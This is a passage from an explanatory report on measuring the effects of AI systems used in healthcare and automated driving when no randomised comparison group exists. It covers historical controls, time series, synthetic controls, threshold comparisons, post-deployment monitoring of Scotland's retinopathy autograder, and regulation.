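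When effects are smaller, the choice of earlier patients can determine the result. The makers of Defitelio, a drug for a liver complication of stem-cell transplants, started with 6,867 earlier patients, which independent doctors narrowed to 123. An interim analysis then raised concerns because these patients had survived much more often than published reports suggested, so the doctors narrowed the group to 32. Of the treated patients, 38% to 45% survived for 100 days, compared with 25% of the 32 earlier patients. The FDA approved the drug because several other sources of evidence supported this result.

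Comparisons with historical controls also tend to favour the new treatment, because care usually improves over time. *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials* finds evidence of this bias in childhood cancer studies. When control patients do better than a trial's planners expected, researchers without that control group would have credited the improvement to the new drug. If an AI lowers deaths from 5.0% to 4.4%, its effect is well within the range of such errors. Historical controls might be enough to evaluate an AI that lowers sepsis from 40% to 10%, as in the earlier example.

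### Adding old patients to a small holdout

A hospital that keeps a small holdout could add historical patients to its current controls, as Pocock intended. The usual method, a power prior, counts each historical patient as a fraction α of a current one. Setting α to 0 excludes the historical patients, and setting it to 1 gives them the same weight as patients in the holdout.

Imagine that the hospital with the new drug holds out 1,000 patients, of whom 4.2% die, and adds 10,000 earlier patients, of whom 5.0% died, with α = 0.2. The earlier patients count as 2,000, so the combined death rate without the AI is

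(1,000 × 4.2% + 2,000 × 5.0%) / 3,000 ≈ 4.7%

The death rate with the AI is 4.4%, so the AI appears to save lives, although the holdout alone would have correctly pointed to harm. Newer methods lower α automatically when the two control groups have different results. But a holdout of 1,000 has a confidence interval of roughly 3.0% to 5.4%, which includes the old rate of 5.0%, so the data give little reason to lower α. A smaller holdout makes the analysis more dependent on the old patients, while making it harder to tell whether their data are misleading. Hatswell and colleagues warn that none of these methods is guaranteed to keep the false positive rate at the intended 5%.

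Harton and colleagues estimate each earlier patient's probability e of being in the current trial, given their recorded characteristics. They keep the patients with the highest probabilities and weight each by e/(1 − e). Before rescaling, a patient with e = 0.75 gets a weight of 3 and one with e = 0.25 a weight of one-third. In simulations, this usually gave more precise results than the trial data alone without adding much bias. The weighting corrects for differences between the patients, but an earlier patient who closely resembles today's gets a high weight even if their treatment predated the new drug. Harton and colleagues therefore recommend using outside patients from the same period as the trial. A hospital using AI for everyone would have to find such patients elsewhere.

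### Extending the old trend

An interrupted time series replaces the assumption that outcomes would have stayed the same with the assumption that they would have kept changing at the same pace. The analyst plots the outcome for each month or quarter, fits a line to the period before the AI, and extends it past the launch. The gap between the extended line and the actual results is the estimated effect. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020), in their *Corrigendum* to an earlier tutorial, write the model as

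Y<sub>t</sub> = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X<sub>t</sub> + β₃(T − T₀)X<sub>t</sub>

Y<sub>t</sub> is the outcome at time T, T₀ is the launch, and X<sub>t</sub> is 0 before the launch and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before the launch, β₂ is the jump at launch, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. The estimated effect k months after the launch is β₂ + β₃k. The β₃ term has to count time from the launch, because otherwise β₂ would not measure the jump there.

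Neighbouring months tend to resemble each other, and confidence intervals will usually be too narrow unless analysts correct for this. The original tutorial, *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (2016), recommends the method for changes that start at a clearly defined time. An AI that staff take up gradually over a year has no such starting time. The tutorial also recommends deciding beforehand whether to expect a jump, a new trend or both.

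*Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* applied the method to a hospital's costs per patient. Costs were already falling by €129 a quarter before the AI was introduced, partly because the hospital had been improving its sepsis care since 2006. At launch they dropped by a further €1,550 (p = 0.05), with no significant change in the trend. A simple before-and-after comparison would have included the earlier decline in the AI's estimated effect. When the pandemic began, costs jumped by €5,128. The analysts could treat this as a separate event because it came later. If the pandemic had begun in the same quarter as the AI, the AI would have appeared to raise costs by about €3,600.

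*The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies* describes the method's ability to distinguish an intervention's effect from secular change as a major strength. As the invented hospital showed, the method can do this only for trends that were already visible before the launch. Overlapping causes are hard to separate even with long records. *Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on breast and cervical cancer screening in Denmark* reports that the pandemic's effect was hard to separate from that of a radiologist shortage, which also affected how many women the programme screened.

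Withdrawing the AI provides a second test. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* divides monthly death rates into periods before, during and after the use of a tool that predicts deaths after surgery. If such a tool helps, deaths should fall when it is introduced and rise when it is withdrawn, and an unrelated event is unlikely to cause both changes. The researchers ran the model on old records to find the patients it would have rated as high-risk, and they treat the analysis as exploratory because those scores were reconstructed.

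### Building a comparison from places without the AI

A synthetic control brings in other hospitals over the same period. No single hospital may resemble the one with the AI, but a weighted average of several might. The analyst

1. collects results from hospitals that have not adopted the AI, called the donor pool;
2. chooses weights, none negative and adding up to 1, so that the weighted average matches the AI hospital's results before the launch;
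3. keeps the weights fixed and calculates the same average after the launch; and
4. subtracts it from the AI hospital's actual results.

In an invented example, one hospital adopts an AI in year 4 and two others serve as donors. A new drug reaches all three hospitals that same year.

| Death rate | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with the AI from year 4 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.4% |
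| Donor E | 6.0% | 5.6% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| Donor F | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| Half E, half F | 5.0% | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.3% |

In a before-and-after comparison of years 3 and 4, the AI's estimated effect is a drop of 0.2 percentage points in the death rate. The interrupted time series gives an estimate of zero, because the old trend also leads to 4.4%. The synthetic control gives an estimated rise of 0.1 points, because the donors got the drug too.

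If donor F had adopted the same AI with the same harm, its rate would have been 4.0% and the synthetic rate 4.35%, which would have halved the estimated harm. If both donors had adopted it, the estimate would have been zero. The method therefore stops working as the AI spreads, and more old data cannot replace the missing donors.

Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller faced this problem in their 2010 study of California's 1988 tobacco programme. They excluded states that had started large anti-smoking programmes or sharply raised cigarette taxes, which left 38. The best match for California was an average of Utah, Nevada, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut. By 2000, Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs of cigarettes per person a year than this average. To test whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the 38 other states as if it had run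 the programme. California's gap was the largest of the 39 relative to how closely each state had fitted its match before the programme, which would happen by chance about once in 39 times.

The last hospitals without an AI may be a poor donor pool. They may be short of money or staff, and even if their outcomes matched those of the adopting hospitals in earlier years, they might respond differently to a new drug. Choosing at random which hospitals adopt last, as in a stepped-wedge rollout, would avoid this problem.

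### Estimating a missing placebo group from people screened for a trial

Drug trials offer two more ways to reconstruct a missing comparison group. PURPOSE 1 tested HIV prevention in young women in South Africa and Uganda. Because effective preventive drugs already existed, every participant got either lenacapavir, injected twice a year, or one of two daily pills. To estimate how many would have caught HIV without the drugs, the researchers used infections among the women screened before the trial.

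Some of those women already had HIV, and a laboratory test can distinguish infections from roughly the last six months from older ones. Ignoring a correction for older infections that the test mislabels, the calculation is

yearly infection rate = recent infections / (women without HIV × average time an infection counts as recent)

With invented numbers, 85 recent infections, 7,500 women without HIV and an average of 0.47 years give 85 / (7,500 × 0.47), or about 2.41 infections per 100 women a year. Bekker and colleagues reported the same rate in 2024 from 8,094 screened women (95% confidence interval 1.82 to 3.19).

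None of the 2,134 women assigned to lenacapavir caught HIV, whereas about 46 would have at the background rate. The rate on one of the pills, F/TAF, was 2.02 per 100, which was not significantly below the background rate, probably because many women did not take the pills regularly. Without the estimated background rate, the trial would have shown that lenacapavir was far better than the pills, but not whether the pills did much good.

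The method assumes that the women who enrolled would have had the same risk as those screened, even though the trial also gave them regular tests and advice. It also assumes that infection rates did not change between the months before screening and the trial, and that the test's definition of "recent" fits the local population. An error of 20% or 30% in the background rate would hardly affect the conclusion about lenacapavir but could reverse the one about F/TAF.

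An equivalent for AI would need patients who arrive from care without the AI, and a test that shows whether they recently had the bad outcome. For example, a clinic that uses AI to manage diabetes could examine new patients for eye damage that began in the past year. If they came from clinics without AI, the damage would reflect how well clinicians do unaided. The method can't measure deaths, because patients who died under their previous doctors never arrive. It also stops working once every new patient has already had care that involved AI.

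### Learning from people who got the vaccine later

The first COVID-19 vaccine trials lost their placebo groups within months, because the vaccines worked and participants in those groups were entitled to them. Follmann and colleagues (2021) showed how to keep estimating protection afterwards with a deferred-vaccination design. Researchers go on following both groups, one vaccinated early and the other late. If a vaccine protects a newly vaccinated person as well in the second group as it did in the first, then

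infection rate without the vaccine = rate in the late group / (1 − protection soon after vaccination)

Suppose the vaccine initially prevents 90% of infections. After the placebo group is vaccinated, 10 per 1,000 people in that group and 20 per 1,000 in the group vaccinated earlier become infected. Without vaccination, the rate would have been 10 / 0.1, or 100 per 1,000, so the earlier group's protection has declined to 80%.

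Moderna's trial provided data of this kind. Baden and colleagues (2021) reported that in July and August 2021, participants vaccinated about 13 months earlier had 77.1 infections per 1,000 person-years, compared with 49.0 among those vaccinated about eight months earlier, who had originally received a placebo. The ratio of 1.57 shows that the earlier group had less protection, but calculating how much it had requires knowing how well the vaccine protected the later group. If the vaccine was still preventing 85% of infections in the later group, it was preventing 76% in the earlier group, but if it was preventing only 70% in the later group, it was preventing 53% in the earlier one. The trial's original efficacy estimate could not be used for the later group because it predated the Delta variant.

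The design therefore assumes that protection depends on the time since vaccination, not on the date. The two groups must also remain alike in other ways, such as how much risk people take. Follmann and colleagues preferred to give the early group a placebo injection when the placebo group got the vaccine, so that participants would not know who had been vaccinated first.

A hospital group could use the same calculation if it first ran a randomised trial and then gave the AI to the comparison hospitals. Suppose the AI initially cut the death rate from 5.0% to 4.4%, a ratio of 0.88. Three years later the comparison hospitals adopt it, and in their first year 4.0% of patients die, against 4.2% in the original AI hospitals. The estimated death rate without the AI is 4.0 / 0.88, or about 4.5%, so the AI's relative reduction in deaths in the original AI hospitals has shrunk from 12% to about 8%.

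This comparison could reveal harm that builds up with use, such as staff losing skills or ignoring alerts. It could not detect the invented hospital's problem, because the AI would prescribe the new drug too rarely in both groups. The calculation relies on the constancy assumption for the initial benefit of 12%. The AI version also has to stay the same, and once the last hospitals have adopted it, there are no new users to compare with the old ones.

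### Human crash rates as a benchmark for automated cars

Studies of automated driving have no randomised human arm, but people still drive nearly all cars. Researchers compare automated cars' crash rates with a human benchmark, which is the number of crashes in public records divided by the miles people drove. Official records take time to appear, so the benchmark usually covers earlier years and serves as a historical control.

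The human and automated driving records have to count the same things. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two crashed cars, so dividing crashes by miles would understate how often each car crashes. Researchers therefore count crashed vehicles. They leave out lorries and motorcycles when the automated fleet consists of cars, and motorways when it uses only city streets. They also give more weight to the districts where the automated cars drive most, since a mile in central San Francisco is riskier than a mile in a quiet suburb.

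The human benchmark also needs correcting for under-reporting. US companies have to report even minor collisions involving automated cars, whereas people often settle small crashes without calling the police. The US road-safety agency NHTSA estimates that police records miss 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. If police record two injury crashes per million miles of human driving, the corrected benchmark is 2 / 0.68, or about 2.9. Automated cars with one such crash per million miles would be 50% below the recorded rate and 66% below the corrected one. The correction matters less for serious crashes, but these are rare, so estimates based on them are less precise.

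Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, made this kind of comparison for the company's driverless taxis. Over 56.7 million miles to January 2025, the taxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than the human benchmark (confidence interval 39% to 99%). At intersections, they had 96% fewer vehicle-to-vehicle crashes that caused injuries. Reductions this large could remain even if the benchmark were considerably wrong. The results cover one company's cars in a few mostly warm American cities and don't extend to other systems or to icy roads.

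Benchmarks go out of date as human-driven cars gain features such as automatic emergency braking. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, measured part of this effect using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's advantage barely changed, but these figures imply that the newer human-driven cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average. Some of that difference may come from who buys new cars rather than from the technology. An automated system with 10% fewer claims than the average human driver would still have had more claims than people in newer cars.

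If nobody updates the benchmark, the error grows. If human drivers have 3.0 injury crashes per million miles and better cars reduce this by 3% a year, the rate ten years later is 2.2. An automated car with a rate of 2.4 would then be 20% below the old benchmark but about 9% above the rate of the drivers it replaces.

Automated cars can also affect how often human drivers crash. They may prevent some collisions by keeping their distance and cause others by braking unexpectedly. In a city full of automated cars, the crash rate of the remaining human drivers therefore no longer shows what would happen if people drove every car. Those drivers may also be unusual, perhaps because they enjoy driving fast or can't afford a newer car. Cities without automated cars could provide a cleaner current benchmark, adjusted for their roads and weather, until automated cars reach them too.

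## Monitoring systems already in universal use

An organisation that uses an AI for every case and has no comparison group can still monitor how the AI performs. Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme began doing this in 2012. Diabetes can block the small blood vessels at the back of the eye or make them leak. This condition, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness but has no early symptoms, so the programme regularly invites people with diabetes to have their eyes photographed.

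### How the Scottish software works

According to the World Health Organization's *Scotland, United Kingdom* (2020), Scotland's screening programme introduced software called an autograder in 2012 to read all the images. The autograder clears about 40% of patients, who need no further assessment until their next screening in one or two years. Human graders assess the rest.

Full coverage took longer than that date suggests. The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Programme's *Annual Report 2015-16* (2019) dates full operation of a rebuilt autograder to March 2014. By April 2016 the autograder was processing 500 to 600 patients a day, enough for the whole country, although faults in the programme's records system sometimes slowed it. It was clearing about 44% of examinations without a human grader. The programme screened 200,699 people that year, so at full coverage the software would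 clear roughly 88,000 people a year.

*Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy* (Fleming, Goatman and colleagues, 2010) describes how the software selects images for a person to grade. It first checks that there is a clear photograph of the required part of each eye, then looks for tiny dark dots, which are swollen or leaking blood vessels and an early sign of the disease. If a photograph is poor or the software finds a dot, a person grades the patient's images. Dirt inside a camera can look like a dot, so the software ignores any dot that keeps appearing in the same place in photographs from the same camera.

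### The comparison made before adoption

Fleming and colleagues ran the software on photographs that people had already graded, from 33,535 patients in Glasgow and Fife. It would have cleared 12,185 of the patients, including 127 whom the human graders had referred to a specialist, recalled early or sent for another type of examination. Seven senior ophthalmologists reviewed these 127 cases. By a majority of at least five, they decided that the software was wrong in 37 cases and right in 63, and they could not settle the other 27. All seven chose the same grade in only 20 cases.

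The software was therefore wrong about roughly 1 in 330 of the patients it cleared. If that rate still held, it would wrongly clear about 270 of 88,000 patients a year. Most of the 37 missed patients had signs of disease near the centre of the retina. In another Scottish study, only 13.2% of patients with such signs received laser treatment, so Fleming and colleagues expected few of the missed patients to have needed it.

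This audit could not find mistakes that the software and the human graders had both made, because the researchers didn't look for disease that people had missed. An earlier study of 6,722 patients had compared the software and human graders with a separate reference grading. People detected 327 of 330 patients with more than mild disease and the software detected 323, a difference that could be due to chance. When patients with mild disease were included, the software detected 90.5% and people detected 86.5%.

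### Having people re-read what the software cleared

Unlike a treated patient, a photograph can go through the process again, so people can re-read a random sample of the images that the software cleared. This shows what a human grader would have decided about the same patients, which provides the missing comparison for the decision but not for what later happens to the patient's sight.

To check its human graders, the programme used to have a senior grader review images each year from at least 500 randomly selected patients per grader, or from all of them if the grader had assessed fewer. Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Standards* (2016) replaced that rule with a general duty to check graders' work according to the programme's protocols. *Scotland, United Kingdom* reports that the continuous internal checks include the autograder's results, but doesn't give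 the number of images that people re-read. The current standards, Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Diabetic eye screening* (2026), don't restore a number either, so it remains unclear how many cleared images people re-read.

The number of patients re-checked matters because mistakes are rare. Suppose senior graders re-read the images of 500 patients whom the software cleared in a year. They would expect to find 1.5 mistakes at the audit's rate and three if the rate doubled, but even at the doubled rate they would find one or none about one year in five. England's programme had a stricter rule for images that its graders classed as normal. In 2015, its software sent at least 10% of them for review, according to PHE Screening's *Diabetic eye screening* (2015), a post from the programme's national grading lead. In Scotland, a 10% sample of cleared patients would be about 8,800 a year. Graders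 would expect to find about 27 mistakes at the audit's rate and 53 if it doubled, a difference too large to overlook. The software would still save nine-tenths of the work of grading cleared patients.

These figures hold only if the re-readers catch every mistake. Re-readers who know that the software has cleared an image may look less carefully, so the programme would have to hide this from them, for instance by mixing the images with others that need grading. It could also include some images with known disease to measure how often the re-readers miss it.

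### The twice-yearly exercise

The programme also runs an exercise twice a year in which all graders, including the autograder, assess the same set of up to 100 images. Goatman, Philip and colleagues (2012) report in *External quality assurance for image grading in the Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy* that the organisers score the exercise against the answers of the most senior graders, of whom there were 15 in 2010. If at least two-thirds of these senior graders agree on whether an image needs referral, their answer becomes the standard. Otherwise the organisers drop the image, as they did with ten of 100 in 2010.

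The autograder detected 96% of the images that needed referral in the spring 2015 round and 97% in the autumn round. In both rounds it correctly cleared 38% of the other images, compared with a median of 88% for human graders in 2010 on a different set of images. The autograder's figure is low largely because the software is designed to pass on anyone with even mild disease, which usually doesn't need referral. This creates extra work for human graders but doesn't cause disease to be missed.

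The exercise can detect a serious fault, such as failure on images from a new type of camera, if the organisers include such images. But it is too small to measure the autograder's sensitivity precisely. The 2010 set had 40 images that needed referral. Software that detects 90% of such images would have about a 22% chance of missing two or fewer of the 40, and so scoring 95% or more.

The images also differ from the programme's ordinary work. Of the 90 images that counted in 2010, 44% needed referral, while the programme referred 3.8% of patients to a specialist in 2015–16. Dropping disputed images is fair to the graders, but it removes cases where mistakes are most likely. The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Programme's draft *DRS External Quality Assurance (EQA) Scheme V 1.2* (2013) describes the exercise as a check on consistency between grading centres; the internal checks are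 meant to cover individual graders. If those internal checks include few of the autograder's decisions, the programme has to rely on the exercise to check the autograder, although it didn't design the exercise to test individual graders.

Agreement with senior graders shows that the software applies their standard to clear cases, but not that the standard is right, because software that repeats an expert's mistakes is scored as correct. Goatman and colleagues mention a suggestion to use patients' eventual clinical outcomes as the standard instead. They rejected it because they aimed to compare graders, not to measure how well screening works.

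### Whether the programme tracks sight loss

The programme's stated aim is to reduce loss of vision, but the main performance figures in its 2015–16 report don't include how many people lost their sight. They cover how many people it invited, how many came, how many it screened successfully, how many it referred and how quickly it sent results. The 2026 standards require health boards to monitor "outcome data" but don't define the term or set a target for sight loss. The detailed performance indicators are in a separate document held by the programme's board.

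The programme does collect some of the data it would need. Zachariah, Wykes and Yorston (2015), in *The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Screening programme*, report that staff test patients' eyesight with a letter chart before photographing them. The programme could therefore compare changes in patients' eyesight after the software clears them with changes after a person does. The comparison would need care, because the software clears the healthiest eyes.

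A rule from 2004, still in force in 2015–16, comes closer to checking outcomes. It requires the programme to review a person's earlier screening results when they develop disease serious enough for referral. The review can reveal that the software cleared an image that already showed the disease, just as an interval cancer can reveal a missed tumour. But it won't catch mistakes in people who stop coming for screening.

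The 2026 standards require boards to buy and maintain grading software to national specifications, and boards and staff to take part in the external exercise. They set no minimum accuracy for the software. Under the same standards, patients can be confident that trained staff have "reviewed and assessed" their results. That is hard to reconcile with software that clears some patients by itself, if the programme still uses it that way.

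Scotland is also preparing a successor to its autograder. In *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme* (2024), researchers trained new software on the programme's images and compared it with the current autograder, using records of 179,944 patients. The new software would leave about 44% of screening episodes to human graders, compared with roughly 56% to 60% under the current one. The researchers used the programme's routine grades as one standard for the comparison. For patients whom the autograder had cleared by itself, the routine grade is the autograder's own, so correctly detecting disease that it missed could count as an error for the new software. Having human graders assess a random sample of those images would avoid this.

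### Comparing patients on either side of an alert threshold

Even when a hospital uses an AI for every patient, analysts can compare patients just above an alert cut-off with those just below it, as noted earlier. Suppose the cut-off is 65. A small error in a blood-pressure reading could decide whether a patient scores 64.9 or 65.1, but staff get an alert only in the second case. If the risk of a bad outcome rises smoothly with the score and then suddenly drops at 65, the alert is the likely cause. This method is called regression discontinuity:

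effect of the alert at the cut-off = risk just above 65 − risk just below 65

Hardly anyone scores exactly 65, so the analyst fits one line to patients somewhat below the cut-off and another to patients somewhat above it, and measures the gap between the lines at 65. Using a wider range of scores makes the estimate more precise because it includes more patients, but those patients differ more, so the result depends more on whether straight lines fit the data.

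Gallo, Shieh and colleagues used this method at Stanford Hospital in California in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024). Every 15 minutes, a model from the records company Epic used 31 measurements to estimate a patient's risk of suddenly getting worse. When the risk score reached 65 out of 100, the patient's nurse and doctor got an alert. The hospital asked them to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive action.

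Between January 2021 and November 2022, 9,938 adults stayed in the four units that used the alerts. The main analysis covered the 963 whose highest score was within seven points of the cut-off of 65. It gave more weight to patients closer to the cut-off, so a patient with a score of 66 counted six times as much as one with a score of 71. The outcome was an escalation of care, meaning a call to the hospital's emergency team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. At the cut-off, the alert lowered the risk of escalation by an estimated 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

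Gallo and colleagues found no significant differences in age or existing illnesses between patients scoring just above 65 and those scoring just below. They also repeated the analysis on patients whose scores no one saw, because their unit either had not started using the alerts or was not part of the pilot. With no alert, there should be no drop at 65, and they found no significant one. The estimate was a rise of 2.7 points (−3.7 to 9.1).

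The estimate of 10.4 points is still fragile. When the researchers added patients more than nine points from the cut-off, the confidence interval included zero. The estimate also applies only to patients near the cut-off. Only 771 of the 9,938 patients ever scored 65 or more. Even if the alert had cut each one's risk of escalation by 10.4 percentage points, it would have prevented about 80 escalations, or 0.8 per 100 patients overall. Patients with very high scores may benefit less, since staff can already see that they are getting worse.

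The effect on deaths is unknown, because the estimate was 0.4 points fewer with an interval from 6.4 fewer to 5.6 more. This uncertainty matters because most escalations are decisions by staff. If an alert has already brought a doctor to the bedside, the nurse may not need to call the emergency team, so calls could fall even if the patient fares no better. Transfers to intensive care fell by an estimated 7.5 points, which was not significant by itself.

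The study also did not isolate the model's effect, because a meeting and checklist followed the alerts. It compared patients with and without an alert in units that all used the AI. If nurses watched patients less closely when no alert came, the resulting harm would appear in the comparison as a benefit of the alert.

### Stanford's earlier plan for a stepped wedge

In 2021, Holdsworth and colleagues at Stanford, including several of the later study's researchers, published a protocol for a modified stepped-wedge study of a deterioration model. They planned to compare three periods, in which alerts went to no one, to doctors only, and to both doctors and nurses. Gallo and colleagues do not mention this protocol. The alerts did start in stages, in one unit in January 2021, a second in May and two more in October, but Gallo and colleagues don't report randomizing the order, and their main analysis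 doesn't compare units that had started with those still waiting.

The two designs estimate different effects. A stepped wedge would have estimated the average effect on all patients in a unit, including any harm to those who got no alert. But with four units and three starting dates during the COVID-19 pandemic, the estimate would have depended heavily on assumptions about how each unit's patients changed. The threshold comparison avoids this problem by comparing patients from the same units and period.

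The method also suits monitoring, because nobody has to wait for the AI or go without it. A hospital could repeat the analysis every year, as long as staff act on the alert and not on the score. If they can see a score of 64 and respond to it, the drop at 65 shrinks. Gallo and colleagues suggest moving the cut-off in steps to learn about other patients. The method is less useful for Scotland's autograder. Even if the programme had a suitable score, comparing patients just inside and outside the cleared group would measure what a human reading adds for nearly normal eyes, not whether the software does better than people.

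### Control charts and cumulative sums

Organisations that want an early warning often use a control chart. It plots a figure over time, with a line at its usual level and limits that chance alone would rarely cross. The share of patients whom the Scottish autograder clears each day could be such a figure. Suppose it processes 550 patients a day and usually clears 44%. Chance makes the daily share vary with a standard deviation of

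√(0.44 × 0.56 / 550) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

Analysts usually set the limits three standard deviations from the centre, here at about 37.7% and 50.3%. If nothing has changed, the share goes above the upper limit about once every two years. In practice the limits would have to be wider, because patients differ between clinics and days of the week.

A drop below the lower limit might mean the cameras are dirty, which makes the software detect dots that aren't there and send more patients to human graders. A rise above the upper limit is more worrying, because the software may have stopped detecting real dots. But it could also mean the programme is screening more people with recently diagnosed diabetes, who have healthier eyes. Someone has to look at the images to find the cause.

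Control charts are slow to detect small changes. If the true share rises from 44% to 46%, it takes about 49 days on average for one day's figure to cross the upper limit. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small deviations:

S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + x<sub>t</sub> − 45%)

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the share cleared on day t, and 45% is halfway between the usual level and the level the programme wants to detect. The sum rises on days above 45% and falls back towards zero on days below it. Suppose the alarm goes off when the sum passes 10.6 points, and the software clears 46%, 48%, 45%, 47%, 46%, 48% and 47% on seven days in a row. The sum is then 1, 4, 4, 6, 7, 10 and 12, and the last value sets off the alarm, although no single day came near the control chart's limit. With this setting, false alarms are about as rare as on the control chart, but the average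 time to detect the rise falls from 49 days to about 11.

Both methods become harder to use when the figure depends on patients' outcomes, because staff treat the patients an AI flags, which changes their outcomes. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding medical interventions*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) developed a CUSUM for this situation that monitors only untreated patients. Those patients are mostly at low predicted risk, and the mix changes as doctors' trust in the AI changes. The method therefore checks whether outcomes still match predictions for patients with given characteristics, instead of tracking average accuracy.

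The method assumes either that the records include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, or that whatever they leave out distorts the comparison by the same amount throughout. Suppose doctors never treat patients who look well, and these patients' true risk is 3 points below that of similar patients. The AI will seem to overestimate risk by 3 points every month. If the gap then grows to 6 points, the method can still detect that something has changed. In simulations, excessive trust in the AI could delay detection, partly because doctors who treat nearly everyone at high predicted risk leave few such patients untreated to monitor.

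In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue for wider use of formal tests. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They propose two tests, each with an error rate fixed in advance. One checks whether the incoming data have changed, and the other checks whether the AI's performance has got worse. Having both is useful because a new camera, for example, may change every image without causing any mistakes. The first test can be run without knowing the correct answers, so the Scottish programme could run it on all its images and ask people to grade more of them only when it detects a change.

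None of these methods can show that the starting level was good. If the autograder had wrongly cleared 1 in 100 patients from its first day instead of 1 in 330, a chart of the mistakes found by re-reading would be centred on 1 in 100 and raise no alarm. The programme can choose a sensible centre line only because researchers compared the software with people before it came into use.

### What regulators require

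Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale. They must write a monitoring plan, then collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its life to check that it still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, such as those on risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The Act doesn't require companies to compare outcomes with those of people working without the system.

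Those requirements are not yet in force. The Act as passed in 2024 set dates of August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, a group that then included many medical devices. An amendment moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). EU medical-device law already requires manufacturers to keep reassessing whether a device's benefits outweigh its risks. This is closer to assessing outcomes, but the law doesn't generally require a concurrent comparison group.

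In the United States, the FDA asked in September 2025 how developers, hospitals and others measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in everyday use. It asked which measures and data they use, how they detect a decline, and what prompts them to act. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025. The request was not guidance and created no duty to monitor. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions, easing its oversight of some of these tools.

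Manufacturers of medical devices in the United States already have to report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and the FDA can order further studies of particular devices. Such reports work best when a failure is visible in a single case. In the hypothetical hospital where the AI caused 200 extra deaths per 100,000 patients, each death would have looked like an ordinary death from the disease, so nobody would have had a reason to report it.

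## Outcomes that take years to appear

Holdouts, staggered rollouts and old records all require outcomes to compare, and some outcomes take years to appear. Outcome lag is the time between an AI's decision and when anyone can observe its result. If an AI misses the signs of an approaching cardiac arrest, the hospital usually knows within a day. If an AI wrongly clears a woman's mammogram, she may feel well for another year, and if she dies because of the mistake, her death may not come for ten years.

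### What each stage of follow-up adds

Breast screening produces its results in stages:

| What researchers count | When they can count it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | Within weeks | Whether radiologists find more cancers with AI |
| Interval cancers | Up to two years later | Whether fewer missed cancers soon cause illness |
| Cancers found at the next screening | About two years later | Whether the AI had found the same cancers earlier |
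| All cancers diagnosed over the long term | After ten years or more | Whether some of the additional cancers were harmless |
| Deaths from breast cancer | After ten years or more | Whether fewer women die |

Sweden's MASAI trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022. Its first report on detection came out in 2023, but the interval cancer results were not published until January 2026.

Measuring an effect on deaths takes even longer and requires far more women. Suppose 3 in 1,000 women die of breast cancer over ten years, and AI prevents 5% of those deaths. By the formula used earlier for holdouts, a trial would need about 2 million women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

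Early results can also be nearly certain before a trial starts. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustMRI, a trial for women whose mammograms looked clear to radiologists but had an AI score in the top 6.9%. Researchers offered an MRI to a randomly chosen group of these women. The first report covers cancers found by MRI, which only that group received, so it was almost bound to have more cancers found. The main outcome, advanced breast cancer over 27 months, will show whether finding cancers early kept them from becoming advanced.

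### Earlier treatment or harmless disease

An additional cancer found at screening might have made the woman ill later if it had been missed, or it might never have harmed her. Finding a cancer that would never have harmed her is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy, that she didn't need. At diagnosis, doctors usually can't tell which kind she has.

Later counts help to separate the two. At MASAI's rates, every 100,000 women would have these cancers:

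| | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 640 | 500 | +140 |
| Interval cancers | 155 | 176 | −21 |
| Total so far | 795 | 676 | +119 |

Even if the uncertain fall in interval cancers is real, it accounts for only 21 of the 140 additional cancers. The other 119 would have appeared at a later screening, caused symptoms after the two years, or never been detected.

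Suppose radiologists then screen both groups again without AI and find 119 more cancers in the group first screened without it. In that case, the AI found the same cancers one round earlier. If they find only 70 more, the remaining 49 cancers are either growing very slowly or harmless, and only longer follow-up can show how many are of each kind. Finding a cancer earlier also does not by itself help the patient. If treatment would have worked equally well two years later, she has only lived longer with the diagnosis, so the final test is still whether fewer women die.

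### Results for a version no longer in use

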